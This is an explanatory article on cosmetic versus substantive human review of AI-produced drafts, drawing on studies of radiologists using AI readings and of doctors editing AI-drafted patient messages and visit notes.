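# Cosmetic human review of AI drafts: sign-off, editing for tone, and how to tell whether anyone checked

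## What cosmetic review is and how it differs from a real check

Cosmetic review changes the tone, format or fit of machine-produced work without testing whether its claims are true or its reasoning holds. It happens in workplaces where a person has to approve an AI draft before anyone else receives it. An AI draft is text, code or a finding that a machine produces for a person to review. For example, a doctor may get a drafted reply to a patient, and a programmer may get a proposed change to a code base.

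These jobs follow much the same sequence. A machine produces a draft. A person opens it, reads some or all of it, perhaps edits it, and then signs it, clicks a button or merges the change. That recorded act is the sign-off, by which the person takes responsibility for the draft and releases it to the patient, the client or the court. Many systems also keep an audit log, an automatic record of who opened, changed or approved what, and when.

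A sign-off can record little about the review behind it. The US Food and Drug Administration's rule on signed electronic records, eCFR's *Signature manifestations*, requires the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". A signature can meet all of these requirements without showing whether the signer compared the document with anything, or with what.

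### One sentence, four responses

Suppose a housing association uses a language model (software that generates text) to draft its annual report. The draft contains this sentence: "In the city's 2025 tenant survey, 38 percent of our tenants had waited more than a month for an urgent repair." An employee has to approve the page. The survey, which is on the city's website, gives 38 percent as the figure for all repairs and 14 percent as the figure for urgent ones. The employee might do any of the following.

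| What the employee does | The sentence as released | What the employee has learned about the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Approves it untouched | "In the city's 2025 tenant survey, 38 percent of our tenants had waited more than a month for an urgent repair." | Nothing |
| Softens the tone | "We know from the city's 2025 survey that 38 percent of our tenants waited longer than we would like for an urgent repair." | Nothing |
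| Fits it to the house template | "Urgent repairs taking over one month: 38% (City Tenant Survey, 2025)" | Nothing |
| Looks up the survey | "In the city's 2025 tenant survey, 14 percent of our tenants had waited more than a month for an urgent repair." | The draft attached the figure for all repairs to urgent repairs |

Approving the sentence without changing or checking it is rubber-stamping. Softening it or fitting it to the template is cosmetic review. Looking up the survey is part of substantive review, which tests claims, omissions and reasoning, and could end in rejection.

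Both halves of that definition matter. A page with a correct number can still mislead if it doesn't mention that the survey reached only sixty tenants, or that the figure doubled in a year, so someone has to ask what is missing. And if the employee who finds an error has no power to hold the page back, the organization can ignore the check.

The cosmetic edits themselves did some harm. The softened version dropped "more than a month", the part of the sentence that a tenant could have compared with the survey. The template version gained a tidy citation, which gives a manager who sees it later more reason to trust a false figure than the original draft did.

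Suppose instead that the survey did give 38 percent for urgent repairs. The employee who looked up the figure would have released the AI's sentence unchanged, and the page would be identical to the rubber-stamped one. Rubber-stamping therefore has to mean releasing a draft both unchanged and unchecked. This is also one reason counting edits is a poor way to measure checking.

### Editing for an hour, checking for a minute

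Engagement is any interaction with a draft, such as opening, reading, editing or chatting about it, and does not imply a check. Interrogation is narrower and means testing the draft's claims against something outside it, such as a source, the reviewer's own prior judgment or a test run.

Editing a draft and checking it can be entirely separate. An employee can spend an hour cutting repetition from the housing report and making its introduction warmer, and still not know whether its decisive figure is right, because they never looked outside the document. A colleague who already has the survey open can check that figure in a minute without changing the draft.

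*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) gives small examples of people who worked hard on a draft but left problems in it. The participants were beginners at audio description, the spoken narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen, and they revised AI-written drafts. One participant, working on a clip from *Tangled*, noticed that the draft had left out an action and added that the woman was hiding behind a clothes hanger. Looking at the video led to this improvement. But the participant still called the heroine, Rapunzel, "the woman", as the draft had. The study treats this as possible anchoring, in which the existing wording influences both what editors write and how they write it.

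In another of its cases, the drafting software took a reference to chili sauce from the video's YouTube description, which the editing screen did not display. A participant trying to improve the description introduced a detail that could not be verified. These individual examples don't establish how often this happens, but they show that editors fixed what they could see and had no good way to check a detail whose source was elsewhere.

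*The AI Fluency Index* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot, classified a larger sample of 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. About 12 percent produced an artifact, meaning a document, code or other finished-looking output. Users in those conversations gave more direction than users in the others. They were more likely to specify a format (by 14.5 percentage points) and refine the result (by 9.7 points), but less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2), check facts (by 3.7) or ask the model to explain its reasoning (by 3.1).

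Across the whole sample, users who refined the output were 5.6 times as likely to question the reasoning as users who took the first answer and moved on, so refining a draft doesn't appear to crowd out questioning it. But the artifact figures show that this link weakens when the output looks finished, as an AI draft awaiting sign-off usually does.

The differences are only a few points, though, and they are correlations. Anthropic also notes that artifact conversations may include more tasks where factual precision matters less, such as designing an interface, and that its method cannot detect checks made outside the chat. It would therefore miss the check by the housing employee who opened the survey in another browser tab.

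### Other vocabularies for the same distinction

Writers on this subject use "interrogation" and "engagement" in different ways, which can mislead readers. The phrase "AI interrogation practices" comes from *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022), a field study of hospital radiologists. It refers to what experts do to relate their own knowledge claims to those of the AI tool. Through these practices, professionals achieve what the study calls engaged augmentation, in which they regularly integrate the tool's results with their own judgment. The study contrasts this with unengaged "augmentation" (the quotation marks are skeptical), which covers professionals who ignore the tool as well as those who accept its results without much reflection. A person who opens a draft, reads it and fixes the commas is unengaged in this sense,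 even though they are engaged in the everyday sense.

More recently, *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) drew on a review of 122 studies to propose the Layered Accountability Architecture Framework, which sets out who is accountable for what when a language model contributes to harm. It separates ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, which involves "active interrogation of evidence, uncertainty, and reasoning". This is nearly the same distinction as the one between the employee who looked up the survey and the employee who did not. A reviewer who rewrites every paragraph for tone and then signs is still doing ceremonial review, because they have not interrogated any evidence.

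Chaturvedi and colleagues report repeated warnings in the literature that review of each output decays into ceremonial sign-off when reviewers have too much to read or the output is fluent enough. Fluency matters because a language model writes supported and unsupported statements in the same register, so a reviewer who attends only to wording cannot reliably tell which statements are true. The framework recommends giving reviewers the evidence, information about uncertainty, citations to the retrieved documents and clear criteria. This is plausible, but the support for it is limited. Most of the studies behind it examined oversight under simulated conditions and rarely measured how often reviewers overrule a system in actual use. The framework is a synthesis of earlier work, and nobody has yet validated it.

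Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, and so to miss errors that an unaided person might have caught. Chaturvedi and colleagues list it, along with ceremonial sign-off, as a problem that arises when people cannot meaningfully review and override a system.

Besides clicking approve or polishing the wording, overloaded reviewers may judge the applicant instead of the content. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), when institutions receive more submissions than their reviewers can examine, approvals continue at the usual pace and the institution appears from outside to be working. Some reviewers approve or reject in batches with little or no examination, while others go by the applicant's affiliation or reputation. Either way, third parties bear the consequences of the errors they miss.

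Translators named a similar distinction some time ago. The International Organization for Standardization's current vocabulary standard, *Translation, interpreting and related technology* (2023), defines revision as examining an entire translation against the original text, and review as examining the translated text alone to ensure that it is accurate for its subject field. If a leaflet tells patients to take two tablets where the original had one, a reviser will see the mismatch, but a reviewer might miss it because the sentence makes sense on its own.

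That does not make the translator's "review" cosmetic. A pharmacist who reads only the English might know that two tablets is an overdose, and she would then be testing the sentence against what she already knows, which is a form of real checking. A subject expert can catch an implausible claim this way, but catching a wrong figure that looks reasonable (38 percent, say, where the source has 14) usually requires the source.

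Practitioners kept mixing the terms even with a standard in place. The introduction to the withdrawn first edition, ISO's *Translation, interpreting and related technology* (2019), notes that people use "revision", "editing", "proofreading" and "review" interchangeably for comparing a translation with the original. A file marked "reviewed", in translation or anywhere else, may have had any of these done to it.

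### When a style-only review is enough

Style edits are still useful. A patient may misread a curt message that is medically correct, and a house template helps readers find the same item in the same place each year. Tone can also be an author's main contribution, as in a eulogy, where checking the dates is not enough. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) examined people revising AI-generated text to match their own style more closely, with varying success. One participant reported adding language from a traditional Church of England eulogy.

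The same participants reported correcting factual content in about 31 percent of the documents they revised, for example by changing "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". The figure is self-reported, but it shows that editing for style can turn into a factual check when the editor knows the facts. People writing about their own lives can compare each line with memory as they edit, which an employee can't do when polishing a paragraph about a survey she has never read.

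A style-only review is enough when little depends on whether a draft's claims are true. If an invitation to a picnic for colleagues calls the park lovely, nobody needs to verify that description. But the stakes depend more on the particular claim than on the type of document, so the date and address in that invitation are still worth checking.

Cosmetic review is also enough when someone else has already checked the facts. Publishing and translation both rely on this division of labor, and it works as long as the earlier check took place. EditFast's *Translated Text Polishing Editing and Proofreading Services* points out that the ISO standard for translation services defines proofreading as work on text that has already been revised, so an order for proofreading assumes that someone has already compared the translation with the original. In its invented example, a health plan has a machine-translated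 Vietnamese handbook that no translator has seen, and asks a vendor to proofread it for fluency. The vendor could do this well, and the handbook would still reach patients without anyone having compared it with the English. EditFast says that it polishes English and leaves the comparison with the source to a bilingual professional.

The order of the two jobs also matters, because an edit for tone can change what a sentence claims. In the same invented contract, the polishing came after the translator certified the text, and EditFast rewrote the clause to put the polishing of the English source first. If the housing association's fact-checker confirms "14 percent of our tenants" and an editor later changes it to "few of our tenants", the fact-checker's approval now applies to a sentence they never saw.

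## Radiologists using AI readings in three hospital departments

Radiologists, who diagnose disease from medical images, have adopted new technology early for decades. In 2003 the US government required insurers to pay for the use of AI tools in breast cancer screening, and breast imaging centers across the country bought them. A radiologist using one examines the images, looks at what the software has marked, and signs a report. Nobody can tell from the diagnosis alone whether the radiologist studied the marks, glanced at them or ignored them.

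Starting in January 2019, Lebovitz and colleagues spent ten months and more than 500 hours observing radiologists at Urbanside, their name for a teaching hospital in a large American city. They followed 40 radiologists in three departments, took notes on more than 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. The radiologists were also training students and residents, so they often explained their reasoning aloud. The researchers also observed cases without AI, for instance during technical outages, to learn how the radiologists worked unaided.

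The chest department looked for lung cancer on CT scans, the breast department looked for cancer on mammograms, and the pediatric department estimated children's bone age from hand x-rays. Each had a tool built on neural networks, which learn patterns from large sets of examples. Published studies reported that each tool performed about as well as radiologists. The tools provided no reasons for their results, and they didn't change during the study because US regulators do not let approved clinical tools keep learning.

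In all three departments, radiologists formed their own judgment before looking at the AI result, so every patient got a human reading. The departments differed in whether radiologists tested the AI's finding before using or discarding it.

### Why a second opinion made the doctors less certain

At Urbanside, the AI readings usually made radiologists less certain of their diagnoses, at least at first, because the readings differed from their own in most of the cases that the researchers observed. The chest and breast tools sometimes failed to mark an area that had worried the radiologist, but far more often they marked areas that had not. The bone age tool roughly matched the radiologist's estimate in only about a third of cases.

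When two radiologists disagree, one can ask what the other saw, and they share enough training to understand the answer. The software gave only a location or a number. Dr. K, a breast radiologist, said of one marked area, "It looks just like the tissue over here, which is perfectly normal". The mark did not show whether the software had made a mistake or picked up a faint pattern that Dr. K had missed. In the pediatric department, Dr. D disagreed with the software so often that she wondered whether she knew how to read bone ages.

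When the software agreed with radiologists, it reassured them. Dr. W, a chest radiologist, felt comfortable reporting a scan as clear once the software had also found nothing. But the software gave its opinion on every case, so it also raised doubts about simple ones on which a radiologist would never have asked a colleague. Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that the tools made radiologists in all three departments spend extra time, even on simple cases.

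### How the chest radiologists tested the AI's marks

A chest CT scan is a stack of cross-sections, some only a millimeter thick. The chest radiologists were looking for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous and that appear as white circles. Hundreds of other white circles on the same scan may be normal tissue or bone. A blood vessel in cross-section looks much like a nodule, but it continues from one slice to the next, whereas a nodule stops abruptly. The radiologists scrolled back and forth, following each suspicious circle to tell them apart.

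After this search, the radiologists clicked an icon, and the display jumped to the first place the software had circled. The software did not explain its marks, so if they had not flagged that place themselves, they went back to the scan to look for reasons. They zoomed in, scrolled through the neighboring slices, and adjusted the contrast to judge the area's size, shape and density. They also looked at the patient's earlier scans to see whether the area had changed. Then they accepted the mark, overruled it, or combined it with their own view.

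Dr. T had finished his own reading when the software circled three places he had not flagged. He examined each one, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Dr. F checked two unexpected marks and recognized both as normal bone, which can look like a nodule where it protrudes. He would have reached the same diagnosis if he had ignored the marks, but he felt more confident in it after checking them.

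Lebovitz and colleagues call this practice engaged augmentation, and it includes overruling the AI after examining its result. The practice had become so routine in the chest department that Dr. V did not want to finish a case without it. When the AI results failed to load one afternoon, she messaged the technician, then phoned, and worked on another case while she waited. After learning that the service was down, she scrolled through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without the AI result.

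The checking took time from doctors who were already under pressure to work quickly, but Dr. F thought it was "worth the extra time". Lebovitz and colleagues don't report how many minutes it took, so nobody can use their study to calculate how many more radiologists a department would need. They warn that hospitals often buy these tools on a promise of efficiency, and that managers who expect the savings may press radiologists to spend less time on each case. That would discourage the checking that made the tool useful in the chest department.

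The researchers also did not measure whether the chest radiologists' final diagnoses were more accurate. They observed careful work and greater confidence, neither of which guarantees a correct answer. They point out that professionals who routinely endorse AI results may reproduce the AI's errors over time.

### Why the other two departments set the results aside

A breast radiologist at Urbanside typically evaluated more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each, on average. When the software marked an area that a radiologist had judged normal, the radiologist usually looked again briefly and dismissed the mark. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," said Dr. L. The department had used the tool for several years, and its radiologists had repeatedly seen it mark scars and harmless calcium deposits.

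Some of these dismissals had good grounds. Dr. Z disregarded a mark because the same mass was visible on images from a couple of years earlier. Dr. I would not call off a biopsy of a worrying area just because the software had left it unmarked. These doctors had examined the patient's images carefully but gave the AI's result little attention. Ignoring an AI result is therefore a different failure from cosmetic review, in which they would have accepted the result.

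But ignoring the tool may have had drawbacks too. One patient had returned for more imaging because a radiologist was concerned about an area on her mammogram. Dr. L checked the original AI output and found that the software had not marked the area. After reviewing the new images, Dr. L judged it benign. The patient might have avoided the extra visit if the first radiologist had given weight to the absence of a mark. This was only one case, though, and nobody could confirm that the area was harmless without the patient's later health record.

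The pediatric radiologists had an easier task. They compared the child's x-ray with a textbook that shows one standard hand for each year of age, and chose the closest match. Their tool was the most like a drafting system, because it filled in the bone age in the report before the radiologist opened the case. The radiologists rarely changed their own view to match the prefilled answer.

Dr. D once estimated a boy's bone age at between eight and nine years, while the software put it close to ten. She tried to work out why, but she had only the same x-ray and the same textbook, and after rechecking both she kept her estimate. The software also gave ages to the month, which the textbook could not support. Dr. D said that if someone asked how she knew a child's bone age was 11 years and 8 months, she would have no answer.

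In published tests, the bone age tool matched radiologists on whether a child's development was normal or abnormal in more than 95 percent of cases. This is consistent with the frequent disagreements at Urbanside, because two estimates can differ by a year and both fall within the normal range. The developers had also published a method for highlighting the parts of the x-ray that most influenced a result. Urbanside had not installed it, although several radiologists there were asking which parts those were.

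Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons why only the chest department interrogated its results: its tool reduced the doctors' uncertainty, they had more time than the breast radiologists, and a CT scan gave them far more to look at than an x-ray. Seniority does not explain the difference, since junior and senior doctors used the tools in similar ways, and attitudes to AI were positive in all three departments. The suggested reasons are plausible but hard to separate with only three departments. It is also unclear whether the chest radiologists checked the marks because they valued the tool, or came to value it because checking the marks had turned up nodules. Urbanside is also a single, well-resourced teaching hospital, and the researchers suspect that hospitals with fewer resources would see more unengaged use.

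Radiologists sometimes recheck even when the image is limited. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who used AI on chest x-rays every day. One said that when the software flagged something she hadn't seen, she rechecked that spot. Another had learned which findings the software often got wrong and rechecked those. These radiologists had used their tools for four years, whereas Urbanside had introduced its bone age tool only in 2018. Lebovitz and colleagues allow that interrogation might develop with longer use. But the Thai radiologists were describing their own habits, and nobody observed whether they kept to them.

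Lebovitz and colleagues count both blind acceptance and unreflective dismissal of AI results as unengaged use, but in the episodes they recount from the breast and pediatric departments, doctors set the results aside. Their study is therefore better evidence of unreflective dismissal than of blind acceptance.

### What hovering over an alert can measure

A much larger study, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), used computer logs instead of observers. It covered 117,063 chest CT scans read by 389 radiologists in one American health system between 2012 and 2024. Doctors had ordered the scans because they suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs. The health system introduced an AI tool at eight sites between 2019 and 2022, so nearly half of the scans predate it. The study compared radiologists with the AI using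 the 53,880 scans for which the researchers had an AI prediction.

The tool gave a yes or no answer. When it detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displayed an orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious region. When it detected no clot, the scan kept its place and got a grey indicator.

The average radiologist agreed with 84 percent of the AI's positive findings and 97 percent of its negative ones. Most patients had no clot, and the AI flagged about 11 percent of scans, so a radiologist who reported "no clot" on every scan would still have had an overall agreement rate of about 89 percent. Agreement on the flagged scans is therefore more informative than agreement on the rest.

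On those scans, radiologists rejected about 30 percent of the AI's positive findings in the first year and about 12 percent by the second, after which the rate roughly leveled off. They may have learned from experience that the flags were usually right, or they may have slipped into automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider both explanations but cannot tell which is correct. Individual rates varied widely. Five years after the rollout, the median radiologist rejected almost none of the flags, while the most skeptical rejected about half.

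The researchers measured how often each radiologist hovered over one of the tool's positive alerts before signing the report, then sorted 153 radiologists into four groups by that rate.

| Group | Alerts hovered over, on average | Agreement when the AI flagged a clot |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 8% | 81% |
| Second | 18% | 88% |
| Third | 26% | 91% |
| Highest | 45% | 81% |

The radiologists who hovered over the AI's alerts most often consulted them five times as often as those who hovered least, but the two groups agreed with the AI equally often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the groups disagreed with it in different ways. Those who rarely hovered may have bypassed the alerts and relied on their own reading ("passive bypass"), while those who often hovered may have inspected the AI's evidence and found grounds to reject some of it ("active vetting").

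Suppose three radiologists each receive 100 positive alerts and report a clot in 81 of those patients. The first reads the scans herself and pays almost no attention to the alerts. The second opens many of the previews, follows the artery in question from slice to slice, and rejects 19 flags because he finds only a blurred image or a normal vessel. The third accepts 81 alerts without looking and hastily rejects the rest. All three have an agreement rate of 81 percent, because the rate measures only how often the radiologist's conclusion matches the AI's. A manager who set a target of, say, 90 percent would still not know who was checking the alerts.

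For the same reason, the 91 percent in the third group could mean that moderate users confirmed the AI's findings efficiently or deferred to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call this level of use a possible "sweet spot", but high agreement is desirable only when the AI is right.

A radiologist's hover rate doesn't prove whether she was careful or careless. If the rate is low, she may have found the clot before the software flagged it, because more than 99 percent of the typical radiologist's alerts arrived after the case was already open. The log also records every hover as lasting exactly one minute, so a stray movement of the mouse appears the same as a long look at the heat map. It doesn't show whether the radiologist then scrolled through the surrounding slices, as the chest radiologists at Urbanside did. Even the group that hovered most left more than half of its alerts untouched.

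The group averages are also less reliable than they look, because they give every radiologist equal weight, whether that person read a handful of scans or a thousand. The quarter of radiologists who read the fewest scans read a median of seven, which at the usual rate would include fewer than one positive alert. A single decision can move such a person's agreement rate from zero to 100 percent. The difference between the four hover groups was statistically significant, but it needs confirming elsewhere.

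The median time to finalize a flagged case was 17 minutes when radiologists hovered and 18 when they did not, so hovering was not associated with noticeably slower reports. These times include interruptions and other work, and the radiologists may have hovered over different kinds of cases. The log therefore doesn't establish how much time checking adds, which is also missing from the Urbanside study.

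### Follow-up scans and the question of who was right

Knowing that a radiologist rejected an AI finding is of limited use unless we also know whether the patient had a clot, so Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked for clues in later scans. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI reading, 1,375 (about 4 percent) had another scan within 30 days.

In some of these patients, the radiologist had initially diagnosed a clot that the AI did not flag. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54 percent of this group and that there was one in 15 percent. In the remaining 31 percent, the radiologist again reported a clot and the AI again did not. In other patients, the AI had flagged a clot and the radiologist had rejected the finding. On their second scans, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 65 percent of cases and that there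 was one in 31 percent.

Patients with a diagnosed clot usually receive blood-thinning treatment, and a clot can shrink or disappear within a month, so the 54 percent may include cases in which the radiologist was right the first time. Among patients in whom the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot at first, both found one again in only 36 percent of the follow-up scans. A clot's absence from the second reading is therefore weak evidence that the radiologist had reported one that wasn't there.

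The rejected flags are equally ambiguous. On most of the second scans, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot, as the radiologist had said at the start. So although Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues emphasize that none of these disagreements persisted, that doesn't show that the radiologists gave way. In the 31 percent where both found a clot, the radiologist might have missed it on the first scan, or it might have formed afterward.

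The percentages also imply small groups, with only about 48 patients whose clot the radiologist alone had diagnosed and about 26 with a rejected flag. These counts are uncertain because one of the paper's figure captions gives a much larger total of returning patients than its text does. Patients who return within a month are also unusual, since doctors order a second scan when something still worries them.

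Death rates are also inconclusive. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged after the rollout. Deaths within a year stayed level, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3 to 5.1 percent, more than chance would readily explain. The increase does not show that the AI did harm, because the patients had changed too. The share of scans from emergency departments grew from 56 to 75 percent over the same period.

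Having other experts reread the disputed scans is a better way to find out whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues did this in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* (2023), using scans of 3,316 patients at a Dutch hospital whose radiologists had worked without AI. They ran a commercial clot-detection tool on the scans and found 95 disagreements with the original reports. Two readers independently reviewed each disputed scan, and a third, senior radiologist decided when they differed. The readers concluded that the radiologists had missed 60 clots and reported nine that weren't there, while the AI had missed 23 and reported two that weren't there.

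On those scans, a radiologist who rejected the AI's positive findings out of habit would usually have been wrong, but one who accepted all of the AI's readings would have missed clots that the radiologists had found. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues did not reread the scans on which the AI and the radiologist agreed, so they did not detect any errors that both had made.

Rereading can also show that the radiologist and the AI never disagreed. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography* used one program to find clots on heart scans and another to extract the diagnosis from the written reports. The two outputs conflicted in 17 cases. A second reading confirmed a clot in 12 and ruled it out in five. But in two of the 12, the original radiologist had mentioned the clot and the second program had missed it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also used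 software to extract diagnoses from reports, so a few of the disagreements in their data may be extraction errors too.

Some scans have no definite answer. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* excluded disputed cases if three senior radiologists discussed them and still could not reach a confident conclusion. In everyday work, a radiologist cannot exclude a difficult patient and has to sign a report.

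In all of these studies the AI's prediction was a mark, an age, or a yes or no, which is easier to check than most drafted prose. A circle on a CT scan shows the radiologist where to look, and the evidence is on the same screen. A drafted letter to a patient may contain a dozen claims with nothing to mark the doubtful one, and the doctor may have to open the medical record to check any of them.

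## Doctors signing AI-drafted patient messages and visit notes

Nearly 90 percent of American health systems have a patient portal, a website or app where patients can message their doctors. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that message volume rose steeply during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high, so doctors often answer messages outside working hours. More than 100 health systems now use AI to help with portal inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

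The doctor usually sees the patient's message with an AI draft below it, and can edit the draft or start a blank reply. Sending the reply counts as signing off. Other software records the conversation during an appointment and drafts the visit note, which the doctor signs into the patient's medical record. A doctor signing a visit note has recently talked to the patient, but a message may come from someone the doctor last saw months ago.

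### Twenty doctors and four planted errors

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington, and gave them 18 patient messages with AI drafts to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained planted errors.

According to Medical Economics, one draft had a typo in the name of a medication and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening buildup of acid in the blood.

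In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed four AI drafts that contained errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and 15 missed the one involving ketoacidosis. Only one doctor corrected all four drafts, and between seven and nine sent each draft without editing it.

According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error, so between four and eight must have edited the draft and still sent the mistake. Some of them may have done only a cosmetic review, while others may have noticed a problem but not fully fixed it.

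Afterward, 90 percent of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75 percent considered them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many sound drafts made the doctors less vigilant. This is plausible, but the simulation couldn't test it because all the doctors saw the same mixture of sound and flawed drafts. Every message also came with a draft, so we don't know how many doctors would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing unaided. And hurrying put nobody at risk, because the patients were fictitious.

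### What happens to drafts in a working inbox

With real patients, many doctors don't use the drafts at all. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) analyzed audit logs for 75 staff in a large New York City health system. The staff used the drafts only 19.4 percent of the time, although usage rose from 12 to 20 percent after changes to the model's instructions. The 19.4 percent is presumably a share of answered messages. The software also drafted replies to the 80 percent of messages that nobody answered, so if the figure covered all messages, almost every reply would have started from a draft.

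Some doctors may set drafts aside with little thought, as the breast radiologists at Urbanside did with the software's marks. An error in an unused draft doesn't reach the patient, so the main harm is the doctor's lost time. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* suggests that the effort of reviewing a constant stream of drafts is one reason for their low use. A second NYU Tandon article, *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message but cautions that reviewing drafts may offset it.

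Other hospitals have had similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes low adoption and a near-universal need for edits in live pilots. In one of the 23 studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, staff sent only 2.6 percent of drafts with little or no editing. The gap between this figure and the simulation, where 35 to 45 percent of doctors sent each flawed draft untouched, may be smaller than it appears, because staff in the live study used only 17.5 percent of the drafts, and 35.8 percent in a later follow-up. If the 2.6 percent counts all drafts, the share of used drafts sent nearly unchanged was several times higher.

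Another study in the same review gives examples of doctors who kept the draft's pleasantries and changed its substance, which is the opposite of cosmetic review.

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, measured how much of each AI draft clinicians kept at a Dutch academic hospital. Over 16 weeks in 2024, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages and started from the draft in 58 percent of them. In more than half of those, the final message had almost nothing in common with the draft, perhaps because some clinicians opened it by accident. Clinicians kept a substantial part of the draft in about a quarter of all replies, where they typically kept 86 percent of its words.

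In one of the hospital's examples, the patient had recently had norovirus, a stomach infection. The draft said that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and advised sending a stool sample after that. The doctor recommended waiting four weeks, named the planned test (for calprotectin, a marker of bowel inflammation), explained what might follow if the result was high, and wished the patient a quick recovery. The doctor had clearly thought about this patient's care, and kept hardly any of the draft's wording.

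The time measurements are harder to interpret. Clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft took a median of 53 seconds between viewing the message and starting to reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who began with a blank page. A typical draft was about 50 words long and would take perhaps 13 seconds to read. The extra 19 seconds would allow little more than one reading of the draft, although clinicians could also have consulted the record while writing. The researchers excluded intervals of more than ten minutes as likely interruptions, and these may have included some of the most thorough checks. Clinicians who used the draft spent less time writing, so the total time was about the same (153 seconds compared with 157).

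Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues take it as a sign of safe use that some specialties edited the drafts much more than others. But they compared only the wording of drafts and replies, and did not assess whether the replies were medically correct.

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written themselves, and estimated how much a clinician would have to add and delete to turn the draft into the reply. They did not observe anyone reviewing drafts. The Dartmouth researchers collected 146,000 conversations from a hospital's patient portal but used nearly all of them for training, so the comparisons cover only several hundred messages.

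"AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one," Sarah Preum, one of the researchers behind a test of AI-drafted replies, told Patient Care Online in *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026). In the test, paid clinicians replied to 300 real patient messages without the usual time pressure. Drafts from three small models, without special training or guidance, contained 26 percent of the content in the clinicians' replies, and only 7 percent of the drafts' content matched anything the clinicians had written. The drafts covered 74 percent of the clinicians' broad themes, such as assessing a symptom or planning a test.

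The other 93 percent of the draft content wasn't necessarily wrong, since two doctors may answer the same patient differently and both answers may be sound. But Seegmiller and colleagues also found that the models were particularly poor at asking patients for more information. A missing question leaves no false sentence to correct, so a doctor may improve every sentence in the draft and still not ask, for example, whether the patient's pain has spread.

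After the researchers trained the models on examples built around the themes, the drafts matched clinicians' replies more closely. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), Timothy Burdick, a physician on the team, says this could save a busy clinician an hour or two a day. The Dutch hospital's experience suggests caution about that forecast.

### What doctors change in notes on their own visits

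Ambient AI is software that drafts notes from recorded consultations. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared drafts with signed notes at the University of California, Irvine, where doctors used two such products. They sampled 200 notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties and divided the changes into 713 edit units, each made up of the sentence or sentences around a change. Eight coders labeled what had changed. A unit could have several labels, so the percentages below overlap.

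| What the clinician changed | Share of edit units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% | "EEG not done" (a test of brain activity) deleted |
| Symptoms | 30.3% | "Cramping" became "Cramping at night" |
| Medication | 27.3% | "Keppra one pump BID" became "Keppra 500 mg BID" (an epilepsy drug, twice a day) |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% | "epilepsy" became "refractory focal epilepsy" |
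| Terminology | 11.6% | "pain" became "myalgia" |
| Language and style | 7.2% | "due to" became "likely due to" |

These doctors changed the content of the drafts, not only the tone. They corrected drug names and the side of the body, and changed a hospitalization to an emergency department visit. One hand surgeon replaced general descriptions with measurements for individual fingers, which someone only proofreading the draft could not have supplied.

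However, the results don't show how often doctors at Irvine reviewed their notes, because the researchers sampled only notes that had edits. The sample leaves out both drafts that doctors signed unread and drafts that they read in full and didn't need to change. An earlier analysis by the same group found that doctors at the hospital edited most AI-assisted notes before signing, but the number of unedited notes that nobody read is still unknown.

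The percentages are also approximate. Agreement between the coders was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.568, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The coding scheme probably undercounts cosmetic edits. It had only two codes for style, hedging and politeness, and none for shortening or rearranging text, although doctors often did both. Coders could label the deletion of a repeated sentence about a blood test as a change to a test, so the 40.0 percent is not a count of corrected errors.

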